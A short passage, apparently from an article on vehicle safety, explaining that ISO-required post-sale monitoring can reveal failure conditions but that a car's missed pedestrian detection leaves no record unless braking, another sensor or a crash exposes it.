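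The monitoring that ISO requires after cars are sold can reveal some of these conditions, because customers drive far more hours than any test fleet. But a car that fails to detect a pedestrian doesn't record the miss, so the manufacturer may never learn of it unless the driver brakes, another sensor detects the pedestrian or there is a crash.
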